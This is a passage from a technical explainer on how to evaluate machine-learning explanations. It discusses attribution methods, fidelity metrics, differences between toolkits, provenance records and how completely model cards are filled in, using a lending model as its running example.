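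Chen and colleagues recommend the opposite choice, conditional values, for biology, where researchers care about the disease and not about one particular model. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than the alternative did, because conditional values share credit among genes that vary together. However, conditional values do not solve the problem of suppressors, as the 0.5 for the payday effect shows.

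Haufe and colleagues accept that attribution can describe a model's function. They object that people use attribution scores to judge whether a model is sound, to make scientific discoveries or to choose what to change in the world, and that all three uses depend on the data. For example, if an applicant's payday really moved, the balance would change too, and the model's output would stay the same.

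Both sides are right about different requirements. For the lender's model, four similar-looking sentences have different right answers:

| Requirement | Should the explanation name the payday effect? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Name every input whose entry can change the decision | Yes | Change the entry and run the model again |
| Flag only features related to repayment on their own | No | Compare repayment rates for different paydays |
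| Flag every feature that improves the prediction | Yes | Train a model without it and compare the accuracy |
| Suggest only changes that make repayment more likely | No | Evidence of cause and effect, such as an experiment |

"Related to the outcome" could mean either the second or the third of these. Among applicants with a balance of −1, the payday effect determines who will repay, so it is related to repayment once the balance is known. If the bank means "on their own", the contract has to include those words.

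Benchmarks can also mix up the two kinds of truth. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) trained networks on artificial data in which 14 or 15 of the 20 features were pure noise, and measured the share of each explanation that went to the noise features. On the three tasks, this share was 16%, 41% and 50% for SHAP, and 17%, 62% and 63% for LIME. Katakam's own method had the lowest shares, at 7%, 24% and 40%. But the right answers come from the formulas used to generate the data, while the explanations describe the trained networks. On the two harder tasks, the networks fitted their training data perfectly, even though the labels contained random noise. They had probably used the noise features to memorise some cases, so part of what Katakam counts as error may be true of the networks.

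Someone who wants the truth about the data may not need an explanation of a model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that accurate models from different families receive different attributions for the same task, and that more data does not remove the difference. *FADO* (2026) therefore skips the predictive model and trains a network on simulated datasets to estimate, directly from a table of data, how changing each feature would affect the outcome.

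### An attempt to remove false positives

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method meant to produce explanations that still describe the model but no longer highlight suppressors. It starts with a local linear formula such as LIME's. It then measures how strongly each feature varies together with the formula's output across real training cases near the one being explained. The feature's score is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the output.

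For the lender's model, the signal is the formula's output. Across all applicants, the balance rises by 1 on average when the signal rises by 1, so the balance scores 1. The payday effect does not vary with the signal, so it scores 0.

PatternLocal does not always remove suppressors completely. Gjølbye and colleagues' proof for a small example uses the covariances of the whole population, but PatternLocal gives more weight to nearby cases. If it uses a weight like LIME's that falls to half at a distance of 2 from the applicant with a balance of −1 and a payday effect of −2, the balance scores 0.66 and the payday effect −0.34. These scores are better than weights of 1 and −1, but the payday effect's score is still not zero.

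The paper's example also reveals a problem with the statistical association property. Two hidden signals determine the label, which is positive if they have the same sign. Each of the first two features contains one signal plus or minus the same noise, and the third feature is the noise alone. LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient gave the third feature substantial importance, and PatternLocal gave it almost none. But one signal is useless without the other, so none of the three features is associated with the label on its own, and the property, taken literally, would forbid an importance score for any of them.

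The main experiment used 40,000 small images with shapes like Tetris pieces hidden in noise. In some versions, Gjølbye and colleagues smoothed the noise so that background pixels resembled the noise on the shapes, which turns those pixels into suppressors. They compared PatternLocal with LIME, five methods that use the network's internals and two edge-detection filters. PatternLocal was clearly best when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. It also did best when the shapes moved and turned, except in smoothed noise, where the edge filters matched or beat it. Those filters don't use the model at all, so the test measures whether an explanation is true of the data.

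The second experiment used 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions. The table gives the distance between the highlighted areas and the lesions (lower is better) and the share of importance that fell outside the lesions. The last two columns include only areas with a score above 0.9.

| Method | Distance | Outside lesions | Distance, top areas | Outside lesions, top areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
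| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both datasets, but the results in their appendix do not support this for the scans. With all areas included, only LIME did worse. With the cutoff, PatternLocal had the smallest distance of all the methods, but Integrated Gradients still placed far more of its importance on the lesions, with results that varied a lot between scans. PatternLocal did improve on LIME by every measure, which is good evidence that the correction itself works.

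### From built cases to deployed models

One failure on a built case disproves a general claim. Since SHAP gives the payday effect a score, no supplier can promise that SHAP flags only features that are related to the outcome on their own. Passing a built case proves much less, because no set of built cases covers every situation in which a real model will be used. Haufe and colleagues describe benchmarks as partial validation for this reason.

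An explanation method's error can differ even between two networks that perform the same task. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the conflict task, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060, while KernelSHAP's rose from 0.470 to 0.574. They suspect that a trained network spreads the conflict over many neurons, so fewer slopes drop to zero.

Gjølbye and colleagues also used the known answers to tune PatternLocal and LIME. They tried 200 settings for each and kept the ones that came closest to the right answer on a separate set of images. They ran several competing methods with their standard settings. A bank can't tune an explanation method this way on its real loans, so it should expect worse results than the published ones.

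Katakam's experiments include real data on credit card defaults, where there are no right answers to check explanations against. The substitute test measured how much accuracy a model loses without the features that an explanation method ranks as most important. All five methods scored within about 2.5% of each other, and LIME, the worst method on two of the three artificial tasks, came first. This does not contradict the artificial results, because the substitute test measures importance across the whole dataset and not for single cases. But the ranking on the artificial tasks would not have predicted the ranking on the real data.

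Success in a single real case can mislead too. In a well-known study, an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the watermark did distinguish horses from cars in the data. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes the conclusion many people drew, that such methods reliably reveal what a model has learned. According to Haufe and colleagues' summary of a controlled study, attribution methods favour eye-catching parts of an image whether or not they are informative, and even if they never appeared in training. The method might therefore have highlighted a visible watermark even if it had been uninformative.

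A bank can make the test more like its own situation by planting a known answer in its real data. For example, it could add a different random number to each applicant's income, include that number as a separate feature and retrain the model. If changing only the random number alters some decisions, the model has learned to use it. An explanation method that gives the number a score fails the requirement to flag only features related to repayment on their own, while a method that omits it when explaining those decisions fails the requirement to name every input that can change them. The test covers only the retrained model, so the bank would still need to argue that the method behaves similarly on the model it actually uses.

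## What do fidelity scores and evaluation toolkits measure?

Testers don't have known correct explanations for a bank's real model, so they have to check its explanations indirectly. They change an input, run the model again and compare the change in the output with the change they expected from the explanation. Software toolkits compute dozens of scores in this way, and the results depend heavily on how the tester changes the input.

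### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features in the explanation's order of importance, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so the output should rise quickly.

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so testers replace its value with a substitute, called the *baseline*. Take the approved applicant with a stable income, low debt and a short credit history, and let the baseline be a refused applicant with the opposite values: an unstable income, high debt and a long history. The loan model then gives these outputs after each of the three steps:

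| Ranking | Deletion | Average (lower is better) | Insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, history | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Debt, income, history | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| History, debt, income | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |

The ranking with history at the top scores worst on both tests. The other two tie on deletion, and the one with income first scores better on insertion, but only because the baseline applicant has a long history, which is enough for approval once the income is stable. With a short history in the baseline, they tie on insertion as well.

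Both tests also use only the order of the scores, so SHAP's +0.42, +0.29 and −0.08 get the same result as +100, +2 and −50.

### Inputs that no applicant could have

If nobody in the training data with a stable income has both high debt and a short history, the loan model and the simpler rule "approve everyone with a stable income" make the same decisions on that data. But a deletion test that replaces the approved applicant's low debt with high debt creates the missing profile, which the loan model refuses and the simpler rule approves. The test would therefore find that debt is decisive in the loan model and irrelevant in the simpler rule.

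This result is correct for the two rules as mathematical functions. However, it concerns an input that neither rule will ever receive in practice, and a neural network's output for such an unfamiliar input may be an arbitrary by-product of training.

*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) lists several baselines for tabular data, including zero, the feature's mean or median, and values taken from other cases. Its benchmark uses zero because this tends to bring a neural network's prediction close to zero. In a lending model, replacing income with zero could create an applicant who earns nothing but pays £1,000 a month on a mortgage. Values from other applicants are each realistic, but the combination may still be impossible.

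*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared baselines before using them. It randomly replaced between 10% and 80% of the features with each baseline and measured how well the model still performed. ROAR instead retrains the model without the deleted features. This avoids unfamiliar inputs but means testing a different model from the one the bank uses.

### Infidelity and sensitivity

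*Infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Let *f* be the model, *x* the input, φ the list of attribution scores and *I* a random change, called a *perturbation*, that the tester subtracts from the input. Then

infidelity = average over *I* of [φ·*I* − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*))]².

The term φ·*I* multiplies each feature's score by the change in that feature and adds up the results. This sum is the fall in the output that the explanation predicts, and *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*) is the actual fall. Lower values of the metric are better.

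For example, the LIME formula with a kernel width of 1.20 gives low debt a score of 0.44. If the approved applicant's debt becomes high, the formula predicts a fall of 0.44, but the model's output falls from 1 to 0, so the squared error is about 0.31. The table shows the average error for the three LIME formulas from earlier, first over the three profiles that differ from the applicant in one feature, and then over all seven other profiles. The last row shows the error for a blank explanation, which gives every feature a score of zero.

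| Explanation | One feature changed | Any other profile |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, kernel width 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| LIME, kernel width 1.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| LIME, very large kernel width | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Blank | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The narrow-kernel formula scores best of the three LIME formulas in one column and worst in the other. Both columns use the same model, applicant and equation, so the reversal comes entirely from the choice of perturbation.

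The perturbation must also suit the type of score. LIME's coefficients are slopes, which a tester can multiply by a change in the input. A SHAP score is a feature's whole contribution to the output relative to a reference. If SHAP gives an income of £40,000 a score of +0.2 and the tester lowers the income by £1,000, multiplying the score by the change (φ·*I*) gives a predicted fall of 200 in the output, which is impossible for a probability. The Captum library's documentation therefore recommends real-valued perturbations for scores that act as slopes and yes-or-no perturbations for scores that measure whole contributions.

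*Sensitivity* measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A common version takes the largest change in the explanation's scores over a sample of nearby inputs. By default, Captum changes each feature by up to 0.02, which is 2 pence if the lender records income in pounds and £20 if it records income in thousands of pounds. For a yes-or-no feature, this default produces values such as 0.98, which no real application contains. The XAI-Units software has a perturbation method better suited to such data. It adds noise to numbers and redraws categories from a list of real values.

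An explanation with low sensitivity is not always a good one. If a model requires an income of £45,000, applicants who earn £44,990 and £45,010 can get opposite decisions, and faithful explanations of those decisions should differ. A blank explanation would also get a perfect sensitivity score of zero.

### One image and four programs

*Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (Le, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the software available at the end of 2022 and found 17 toolkits with 86 evaluation metrics. It sorted the metrics by the twelve Co-12 properties described earlier. Quantus, a library devoted to evaluation, covered the most properties, with six, and eight toolkits covered only one. No toolkit had a metric for covariate complexity, composition, confidence, context or controllability.

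Most of the metrics were for feature attributions and image heatmaps. Only two could evaluate decision trees or rules, and none was for counterfactuals, so none of the 17 toolkits would have covered the bank's refusal letters. A tester can, however, check those letters without a toolkit.

Le and colleagues also tested whether different programs give the same result for the same metric. They chose infidelity because more toolkits included it than any other metric. They took one handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and explained a network's prediction with Integrated Gradients, GradientShap (a version of SHAP that uses gradients) and Saliency (the plain gradient). Then they computed the infidelity of each explanation with Yeh and colleagues' original code and three toolkits:

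| Program | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

Le and colleagues used the default settings and attribute the differences to the programs' default perturbations. The formula squares the error, so a perturbation ten times as large can produce a score a hundred times as large. When many pixels change at once, many small errors can also add up before being squared.

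The toolkits' documentation shows further differences. InterpretDL's documentation describes its version as a normalised distance, which may explain its low values. The current version of Quantus replaces pixels with black, draws ten perturbations and does not normalise the explanation. Captum requires users to supply their own perturbation for infidelity, so its values must depend on a choice that Le and colleagues do not describe.

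A requirement such as "infidelity below 2" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the program and its settings. Integrated Gradients would pass with the original code and fail with all three toolkits. If the model's output is a probability, even a blank explanation passes, because no change in the output can exceed 1. A supplier could also pass by choosing tiny perturbations. The infidelity code in BEExAI, Sithakoul and colleagues' library, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. If a model is nearly linear over such small changes, attribution scores that are wrong by 1 for each of thirty features would have an infidelity of only about 0.0003.

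All four programs ranked the three methods in the same order. This is encouraging, but it comes from one image and only three methods, one of which produced a visibly noisy explanation. The gaps between the methods varied from program to program. Integrated Gradients would meet a requirement of less than half Saliency's infidelity in three of the programs but not in Captum, where its infidelity is 77% of Saliency's. Le and colleagues advise against comparing values from different toolkits and want researchers to report the toolkit version and settings with every result.

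### What has changed since the survey

pepy.tech's *quantus* page lists version 0.6.0, from July 2025, as the latest release of Quantus. According to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, this version replaced the code for five fidelity metrics to make them faster. The developers compared the new results with the old ones and report that metrics without randomness matched, while statistical tests for the others showed strong agreement in more than 90% of cases. Version 0.3.0 had changed how Quantus normalises explanations by default, because the old method treated positive and negative scores differently. These changes matter in practice, as about 40% of recent downloads were of versions older than 0.6.0.

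In 2024, Sithakoul and colleagues counted only two metrics in Captum, infidelity and sensitivity, compared with 37 in Quantus and 22 in OpenXAI. Captum is now at version 0.9.0, and its *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* page still lists both. OpenXAI is the most relevant of the three to a lender because it includes credit datasets and publishes rankings of explanation methods on six tabular datasets. But the same study found that OpenXAI supported only neural networks and logistic regression, so a lender using a tree ensemble could not rely on those rankings.

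Several newer libraries add features that older ones lack. BEExAI computes nine metrics for tabular data and also supports regression. attribench calculates infidelity for each combination of the perturbations and model output forms that a user specifies, which would show a bank how much a result depends on those choices. The library *xai_evals* (2025) uses Quantus to compute its metrics for images, so a matching Quantus score would not independently confirm its result for an image.

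Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, evaluate *prototypes*, representative examples that a model compares with each new case. They developed metrics for seven of the Co-12 properties, including covariate complexity and confidence, which no toolkit in Le and colleagues' survey covered, but the metrics require a particular kind of neural network. Monke and colleagues leave context and coherence to user studies. They do not score composition or controllability, because current prototype methods do not differ in either.

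The explanations themselves can also depend on the software. In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) ran Integrated Gradients on 443 heart recordings with two toolkits, one based on Captum and the other on the Zennit library. Both used 50 calculation steps and a baseline of zero. The average rank correlation between the two toolkits' scores was −0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The other four explanation methods they compared gave identical results in both toolkits.

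In Peter and colleagues' example, only the Zennit version highlights the pattern that cardiologists look for, which makes it more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. An auditor could first check whether the Integrated Gradients scores add up, as they should, to the difference between the model's outputs for the recording and the baseline. Captum can report any discrepancy. A large discrepancy would show that a result is wrong, but individual scores could still be wrong when the discrepancy is small.

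### Do the metrics agree with one another?

Saifullah and colleagues compared 17 metrics on models that read documents such as forms and invoices, using 13 explanation methods and eight datasets. Several fidelity metrics correlated moderately or strongly with one another, but infidelity did not correlate with the others, and neither did *monotonicity*, a metric based on adding features one after another. Saifullah and colleagues consider both unreliable.

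Many of the other metrics replace features with a baseline and measure the change in the output, so they could share the same error, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Occlusion, the most faithful method overall, also works by replacing features and measuring the change. This gave it an advantage in these tests, so its success doesn't show that it would be best for other purposes.

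Metrics can also disagree because they test different claims. Suppose another lender approves applicants who have a stable income and low debt, or a guarantor and collateral, and an applicant has all four. Two explanations each name two features:

| Explanation | Replace only the named features | Keep only the named features |
|---|---|---|
| Stable income and low debt | Still approved | Still approved |
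| Stable income and a guarantor | Refused | Refused |

The second explanation scores better on *comprehensiveness*, which measures how far the output falls when the tester removes the named features. The first scores better on *sufficiency*, which measures how little the output falls when the tester keeps only those features. Neither metric is wrong, because the first explanation is a sufficient reason for the approval and the second is a smallest set of changes that would reverse it.

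Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any one of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order from the other two. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because a list of features or scores does not by itself specify a claim about the model. Someone has to choose the claim, the inputs to compare and the way to combine the results, and justify those choices for the intended use.

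Their main example is the US requirement that lenders give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a kind of Shapley value that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues think the reference should be close to the approval threshold, since the refusal letter explains why the applicant fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature.

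Features that act together are harder to treat. In one of Shanklin and colleagues' examples, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 of the 4 points to each feature in the combination, so a letter that gives two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use was wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

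Testing one change at a time has the opposite weakness, because it can miss features that matter in combination. The loan model refuses an applicant with an unstable income, high debt and a short history, and would still refuse if only one of these improved, so the test would give all three features a score of zero. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a general rule for these cases, and a lender has to decide whether to use its letters to explain how much each feature contributed to the refusal or to direct applicants to useful changes.

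### Can metrics be validated?

One test of a metric is whether it scores real explanations better than random ones. Sithakoul and colleagues include this check in their benchmark, using random scores in the same range as the real ones. A metric that fails the test on the bank's own model is useless for that model. But passing doesn't show that a metric ranks real explanations reliably. All three LIME formulas had better infidelity than a blank explanation with either set of perturbations, yet their ranking changed between the two sets.

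Testers can also apply a metric to models with known answers, as in the previous section, or rerun it with different settings. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) cites earlier findings that fidelity metrics can be statistically unreliable and inconsistent, and argues against judging explanations by fidelity alone. Using more metrics helps only if they test different things, since ten versions of the deletion metric with the same unrealistic baseline would all repeat the same mistake.

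*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) attributes conflicting results in earlier studies to inconsistent baselines, datasets and masking thresholds, so it uses the same Quantus settings throughout. Using the same settings makes its comparisons fairer but cannot show that those settings were right.

### Writing a threshold that means something

A bank can replace "infidelity below 2" with a requirement such as: *on the agreed test file, the average infidelity of the supplier's scores shall be at most a quarter of that of a blank explanation, under the settings in the appendix.* The comparison with a blank explanation prevents the supplier from passing merely by shrinking the perturbations. The fraction is illustrative, and the appendix would need entries like these:

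| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Explanation method | LIME, with the code version, kernel width, number of samples and seed |
| Evaluation software | Captum 0.9.0 |
| Model output | Probability of repayment, from a stored version of the model |
| Perturbation | Replace one, two or three features, each number equally often |
| Baseline | Values from a randomly chosen applicant just above the approval threshold |
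| Test cases | 1,000 refused applications, with 200 perturbations each and a fixed seed |

The bank has to agree on these settings before it sees any results. For the loan model's approved applicant, the formula from the narrow LIME kernel meets the quarter threshold if the tester changes one feature at a time, but fails if the tester uses all seven other profiles. The formula from the very large kernel fails the first test and passes the second, so a supplier who could choose the perturbation afterwards could get either formula accepted.

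The scale of the model's output also affects the score. A rise in probability from 50% to 51% is as large as one from 98% to 99%, but in log-odds, which many credit models use, the second rise is almost 18 times as large. Infidelity squares such differences, so the explanation that scores best can differ between the two scales.

With the settings fixed, the bank can use a score to check whether one method predicts the model's responses better than another on the agreed cases, or whether an update has made the explanations worse. It can use a deletion test to check a specific claim, such as *replacing the two factors named in the letter with the values of the agreed approved applicant shall lead to approval in at least 95% of cases*. For stability, the bank should state the permitted change in real units, such as £100 of income. It should also test fidelity on the same cases, because a blank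 explanation never changes and would pass a test of stability alone.

None of these scores can show whether the requirement "explanations shall be faithful" has been met until the contract defines the claim that an explanation expresses. An average score also cannot guarantee that a particular letter is correct.

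## Can records show that a requirement has been met?

A bank that wants to repeat a fidelity test next year needs the model, test cases and settings it used this year. Its contract can require the supplier to save them, and an auditor can check by opening the files. Vonderhaar and colleagues argue that saving the right records also verifies that a model is interpretable, a requirement they otherwise consider impossible to measure.

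### From interpretability to a checklist

Their method first replaces the interpretability requirement with a provenance requirement, on the grounds that people can understand a model's behaviour if they can trace it from the training data to the finished model. It then replaces the provenance requirement with functional requirements that specify what to save.

For a linear regression, this gives seven requirements. The first three are general: the development pipeline shall provide interpretations of predictions for the user, keep everything it produces traceable, and save provenance for this purpose. The other four form a checklist. The pipeline shall save:

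- the training dataset
- the testing dataset
- the preprocessing steps
- the regression function.

An auditor can verify these four by inspection. Vonderhaar and colleagues reason that if the files exist, the system meets the provenance requirement and therefore the interpretability requirement. The checklist depends on the model, so a regression with several features might also need a record of how the developers selected the features.

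They stored the records with yProv4ML, an open-source Python library. A developer adds one command at the start of the training script, one at the end, and one in between for each thing to record (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025, *yProv4ML*). The library distinguishes *artifacts* (files, such as saved versions of the model), *parameters* (values logged once, such as the number of layers) and *metrics* (values that change during training, such as the error). It also saves some information automatically, including which software libraries the script requires.

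The output follows PROV, a provenance standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. PROV represents history as a graph of entities, activities and agents. For the loan model, the file of past loans would be an entity, the training run an activity and the analyst who started it an agent. An open standard is useful because most machine learning frameworks save provenance in their own formats, which makes records hard to share or combine, according to *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025). Converters exist for some of these formats. MLflow2PROV, for example, turns records from the tracking tool MLflow into PROV graphs and adds the history of the code.

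yProv4ML could not store preprocessing steps properly. Vonderhaar and colleagues had to save them as parameters, which they call incorrect, and the example code by Padovani and colleagues does the same. A parameter is only a labelled value attached to the run. A chain of activities would also show which data went into each step and which came out. And because developers choose most of what to log, a cleaning step that they forget will be missing from the file.

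### Two experiments

The first experiment used a simple linear regression from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and code. Vonderhaar and colleagues saved its provenance and then repeated the recorded steps in Microsoft Excel. They removed empty data points, standardised the input variable and ran Excel's regression tool, which returned the same function as the original code.

This tests the records, because if the file had left out the standardisation, Excel would have returned a different slope, revealing the omission. But a linear regression is the easiest case, since a given set of points normally has only one best-fitting line, and any correct program will find it. A neural network usually starts from random weights, so two training runs on the same data can produce different models. Its records would also need to include the random seed and the software versions.

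The second experiment used a black-box classifier that predicts whether someone has a high income, from features such as age, education and weekly working hours. Nobody could simulate this model in a spreadsheet, so Vonderhaar and colleagues generated counterfactuals with DiCE. The checklist included the selected features and the counterfactuals instead of a regression function.

The result is a drawing of a space whose three dimensions are age, education and working hours, with a sphere that contains the cases with a "high income" prediction. Vonderhaar and colleagues conclude that people can use such a drawing to understand how changes in the inputs affect the predictions, and they count the requirement as verified. They do not report how many of the counterfactuals really changed the prediction, or how well the sphere matches the classifier.

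Even correct counterfactuals can give a misleading picture of which applicants a model approves. In the loan model, the approved applicant has a stable income, low debt and a short credit history. A single change, to either high debt or an unstable income, would lead to refusal. Someone might conclude from these two counterfactuals that the lender accepts only people with a stable income and low debt, but the model also approves applicants with a stable income, high debt and a long history.

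The second checklist also omits the classifier. An auditor who has the data and the counterfactuals but not the classifier cannot check whether a suggested change would alter the decision. A bank should therefore add the classifier to the checklist.

Vonderhaar and colleagues did not run a third experiment for surrogates such as LIME. They reason that a surrogate is itself an interpretable model, so the regression experiment already covers it. However, a surrogate also has to match the black box. The crude surrogate that approves every loan applicant with a stable income is easy to record and rebuild, but checking its own records would not show that it disagrees with the black box about some applicants.

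### Does a complete record make a model interpretable?

Vonderhaar and colleagues say that their method defines the data people need to use explanation methods, rather than replacing those methods, and so helps to confirm that a system *can* be interpreted. They also make the stronger claim that their work "successfully verifies" the interpretability requirement for two models.

The regression experiment supports the modest claim but not the strong one. Suppose the bank trains a forest of 400 decision trees and saves the datasets, the preprocessing steps and every tree. It has completed the same kind of checklist, and an auditor with a computer can reproduce every decision, but no loan officer can follow 400 trees at once. Records are not necessary for interpretability either. Anyone who reads the loan model's rule can apply it, even if the bank has deleted the training data. The Kaggle regression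 was interpretable because it is a straight line, and would have been equally interpretable without the file.

Engineers often replace a vague quality with something they can measure, and they rarely prove the two equivalent. The substitute is useful only if it tends to fail when the quality is missing. This checklist does not meet that condition, because it gives the same result for the straight line and the forest.

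Records cannot establish that an explanation is faithful either. In an earlier example, a SHAP score of −0.04 for a short credit history led to a false reason in a refusal letter. An auditor with the stored model, SHAP code and reference population would reproduce that score, but the reason would still be false.

The auditor can still discover the error from the same files by running the stored model with a long history. If the bank had kept only the letter and later replaced the model, the auditor could not run this test. Checking fidelity therefore often requires records, though they cannot replace the check. The files may also include a questionnaire on the separate matter of whether applicants understand the letter, but the evidence for that comes from the applicants' answers, which the file only preserves.

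Records also help find the cause of a problem. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses explanation methods to identify the data that influenced a model's strange behaviour, then traces those data back through a provenance graph to the preprocessing step responsible. In lending, that step might be one that replaced missing incomes with zero. This could provide the deeper kind of explanation that Sheh and Monteath found researchers had neglected, but it depends on the explanation method identifying the right data.

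### Requirements for an industrial pipeline

Companies that regularly retrain their models need to keep records continuously. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023) sets out requirements for a pipeline that trains, deploys, monitors and explains models. In one example, sensors measure vibrations in a pulp mill's machines. Vibration analysts use explanations to check the model during development, and operators later decide whether to follow its recommendations.

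The requirements come from interviews with four project partners and a workshop with industrial experts, software engineers and researchers. "Must" marks a compulsory requirement, "should" a desirable one and "may" an optional one. The table summarises the requirements for explanations. An *explainer* is a method or program that produces explanations.

| Area | Must | Should or may |
|---|---|---|
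| Support | Support post-hoc explanations and interpretable models | May support methods that explain the data without the model |
| Traceability | Track the explainers used with each model and the explanations they generate | Should track the data and domain knowledge used to generate explanations |
| Review | Show explanations in the existing feedback interfaces | Should let experts review and correct a model through its explanations |
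| Feedback | Let people comment on explainers and compare explainers, models and data | Should build this into the existing feedback interfaces |
| Monitoring | – | Should track completeness, stability, fidelity and relevance |

An auditor can verify most of the "must" requirements by inspecting the system. Measuring explanation quality is only a "should" requirement, and Faubel and colleagues set no thresholds for it. A pipeline could therefore meet every "must" requirement and still show operators false explanations.

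Tracking the data used to generate an explanation is also only recommended ("should"), not required. For SHAP, these data include the reference population, and a pipeline that doesn't store it cannot reproduce the scores. A bank that adopts this list should therefore require this tracking.

When the paper appeared, Faubel and colleagues had built only some of the components. The University of Hildesheim had released a public version in which MLflow can store and track explanations. Its feedback component was a prototype that did not yet accept comments on explanations, although this is a "must" requirement. A project team in the electronics industry had a working system for image classifiers, with versioned models and an interface for correcting predictions. The team was still working on displaying explanations, and the system had no automatic retraining, alerts or data monitoring. The project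 left evaluation of the explanation components for later.

### Model cards, FactSheets and Toolsheets

Provenance files are too detailed for most readers, so researchers have proposed several kinds of summary. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the *model card*, a short document on a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. IBM researchers proposed the *FactSheet*, which a supplier fills in for a whole AI service, much as manufacturers declare that a product conforms to a standard. The *XAI Toolsheet*, from 2022, is a one-page summary for comparing explanation tools. Sokol and Flach's *Explainability Fact Sheets* describe explanation methods.

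| Document | Subject | Information on explanations | What the bank could describe with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A trained model | No section in the original proposal | The loan model |
| FactSheet | An AI service | Whether and how the service explains its outputs, for whom, and any tests with people | The loan system, including its letters |
| XAI Toolsheet | An explanation tool | The whole sheet | DiCE |
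| Explainability Fact Sheet | An explanation method or its implementation | The whole sheet | Counterfactuals in general, or DiCE |

The FactSheet is the best match because the bank's requirements for its letters apply to the whole loan system. A model card could be complete without mentioning that applicants receive letters. An Explainability Fact Sheet for DiCE would describe the tool's general strengths and weaknesses, but the bank would still have to add results for its own model. All four documents require only disclosure.

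### How often developers fill in model cards

Most of the evidence on adoption concerns model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers have published almost three million models. In the largest recent audit, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They used software that converts each model's public documentation into a standard list of fields. About 84% of the models generate text, but the breakdown by task also allows a calculation for classifiers:

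| Field | All models | Text classifiers (1,266) | Image classifiers (1,082) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 73% | 71% | 93% |
| Dataset | 39% | 57% | 84% |
| Research paper | 14% | 28% | 71% |
| Technical limitations | 17% | 36% | 20% |
| Safety risks | 10% | 13% | 4% |

The software also has a field for explainability, which was empty for every model. This result is probably misleading, because the field for intended use was also empty for every model, whereas *Learning From the Best* (2026) reviewed 18 popular model cards by hand and found that 12 had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way their software extracts information may affect which fields appear.

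Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) provide a more credible figure in *AI Transparency Atlas*. Of the 100 Hugging Face model cards they examined, more than 80 did not address interpretability, whereas over 90 described the model's architecture. They also found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, which helps to explain why software overlooks so much.

Documentation of limitations has apparently not improved. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports a limitations section in 17.4% of 32,111 model cards from October 2022, close to the 16.7% for all models in the 2026 audit. The two studies selected and searched the cards differently, so the comparison is rough. In the older study, 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 15% had one on evaluation.

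A study of classifiers alone found much less information in model cards. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) had four people check 39 items in the cards of 500 text sentiment classifiers. Of these cards, 96% contained no information on bias, risks and limitations, and only about 15% disclosed the training data, the first item on the provenance checklist above. Information was scarce partly because the sample includes many models that hardly anyone downloads.

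A completed field can also be uninformative or wrong. In the 2026 audit, 99.99% of the models had a description, but only 0.22% had one with more than placeholder text. Kadasi and colleagues tested the sentiment models and concluded that about 88% of the authors had overstated their model's performance. An auditor who only checks whether a field contains text would miss both problems.

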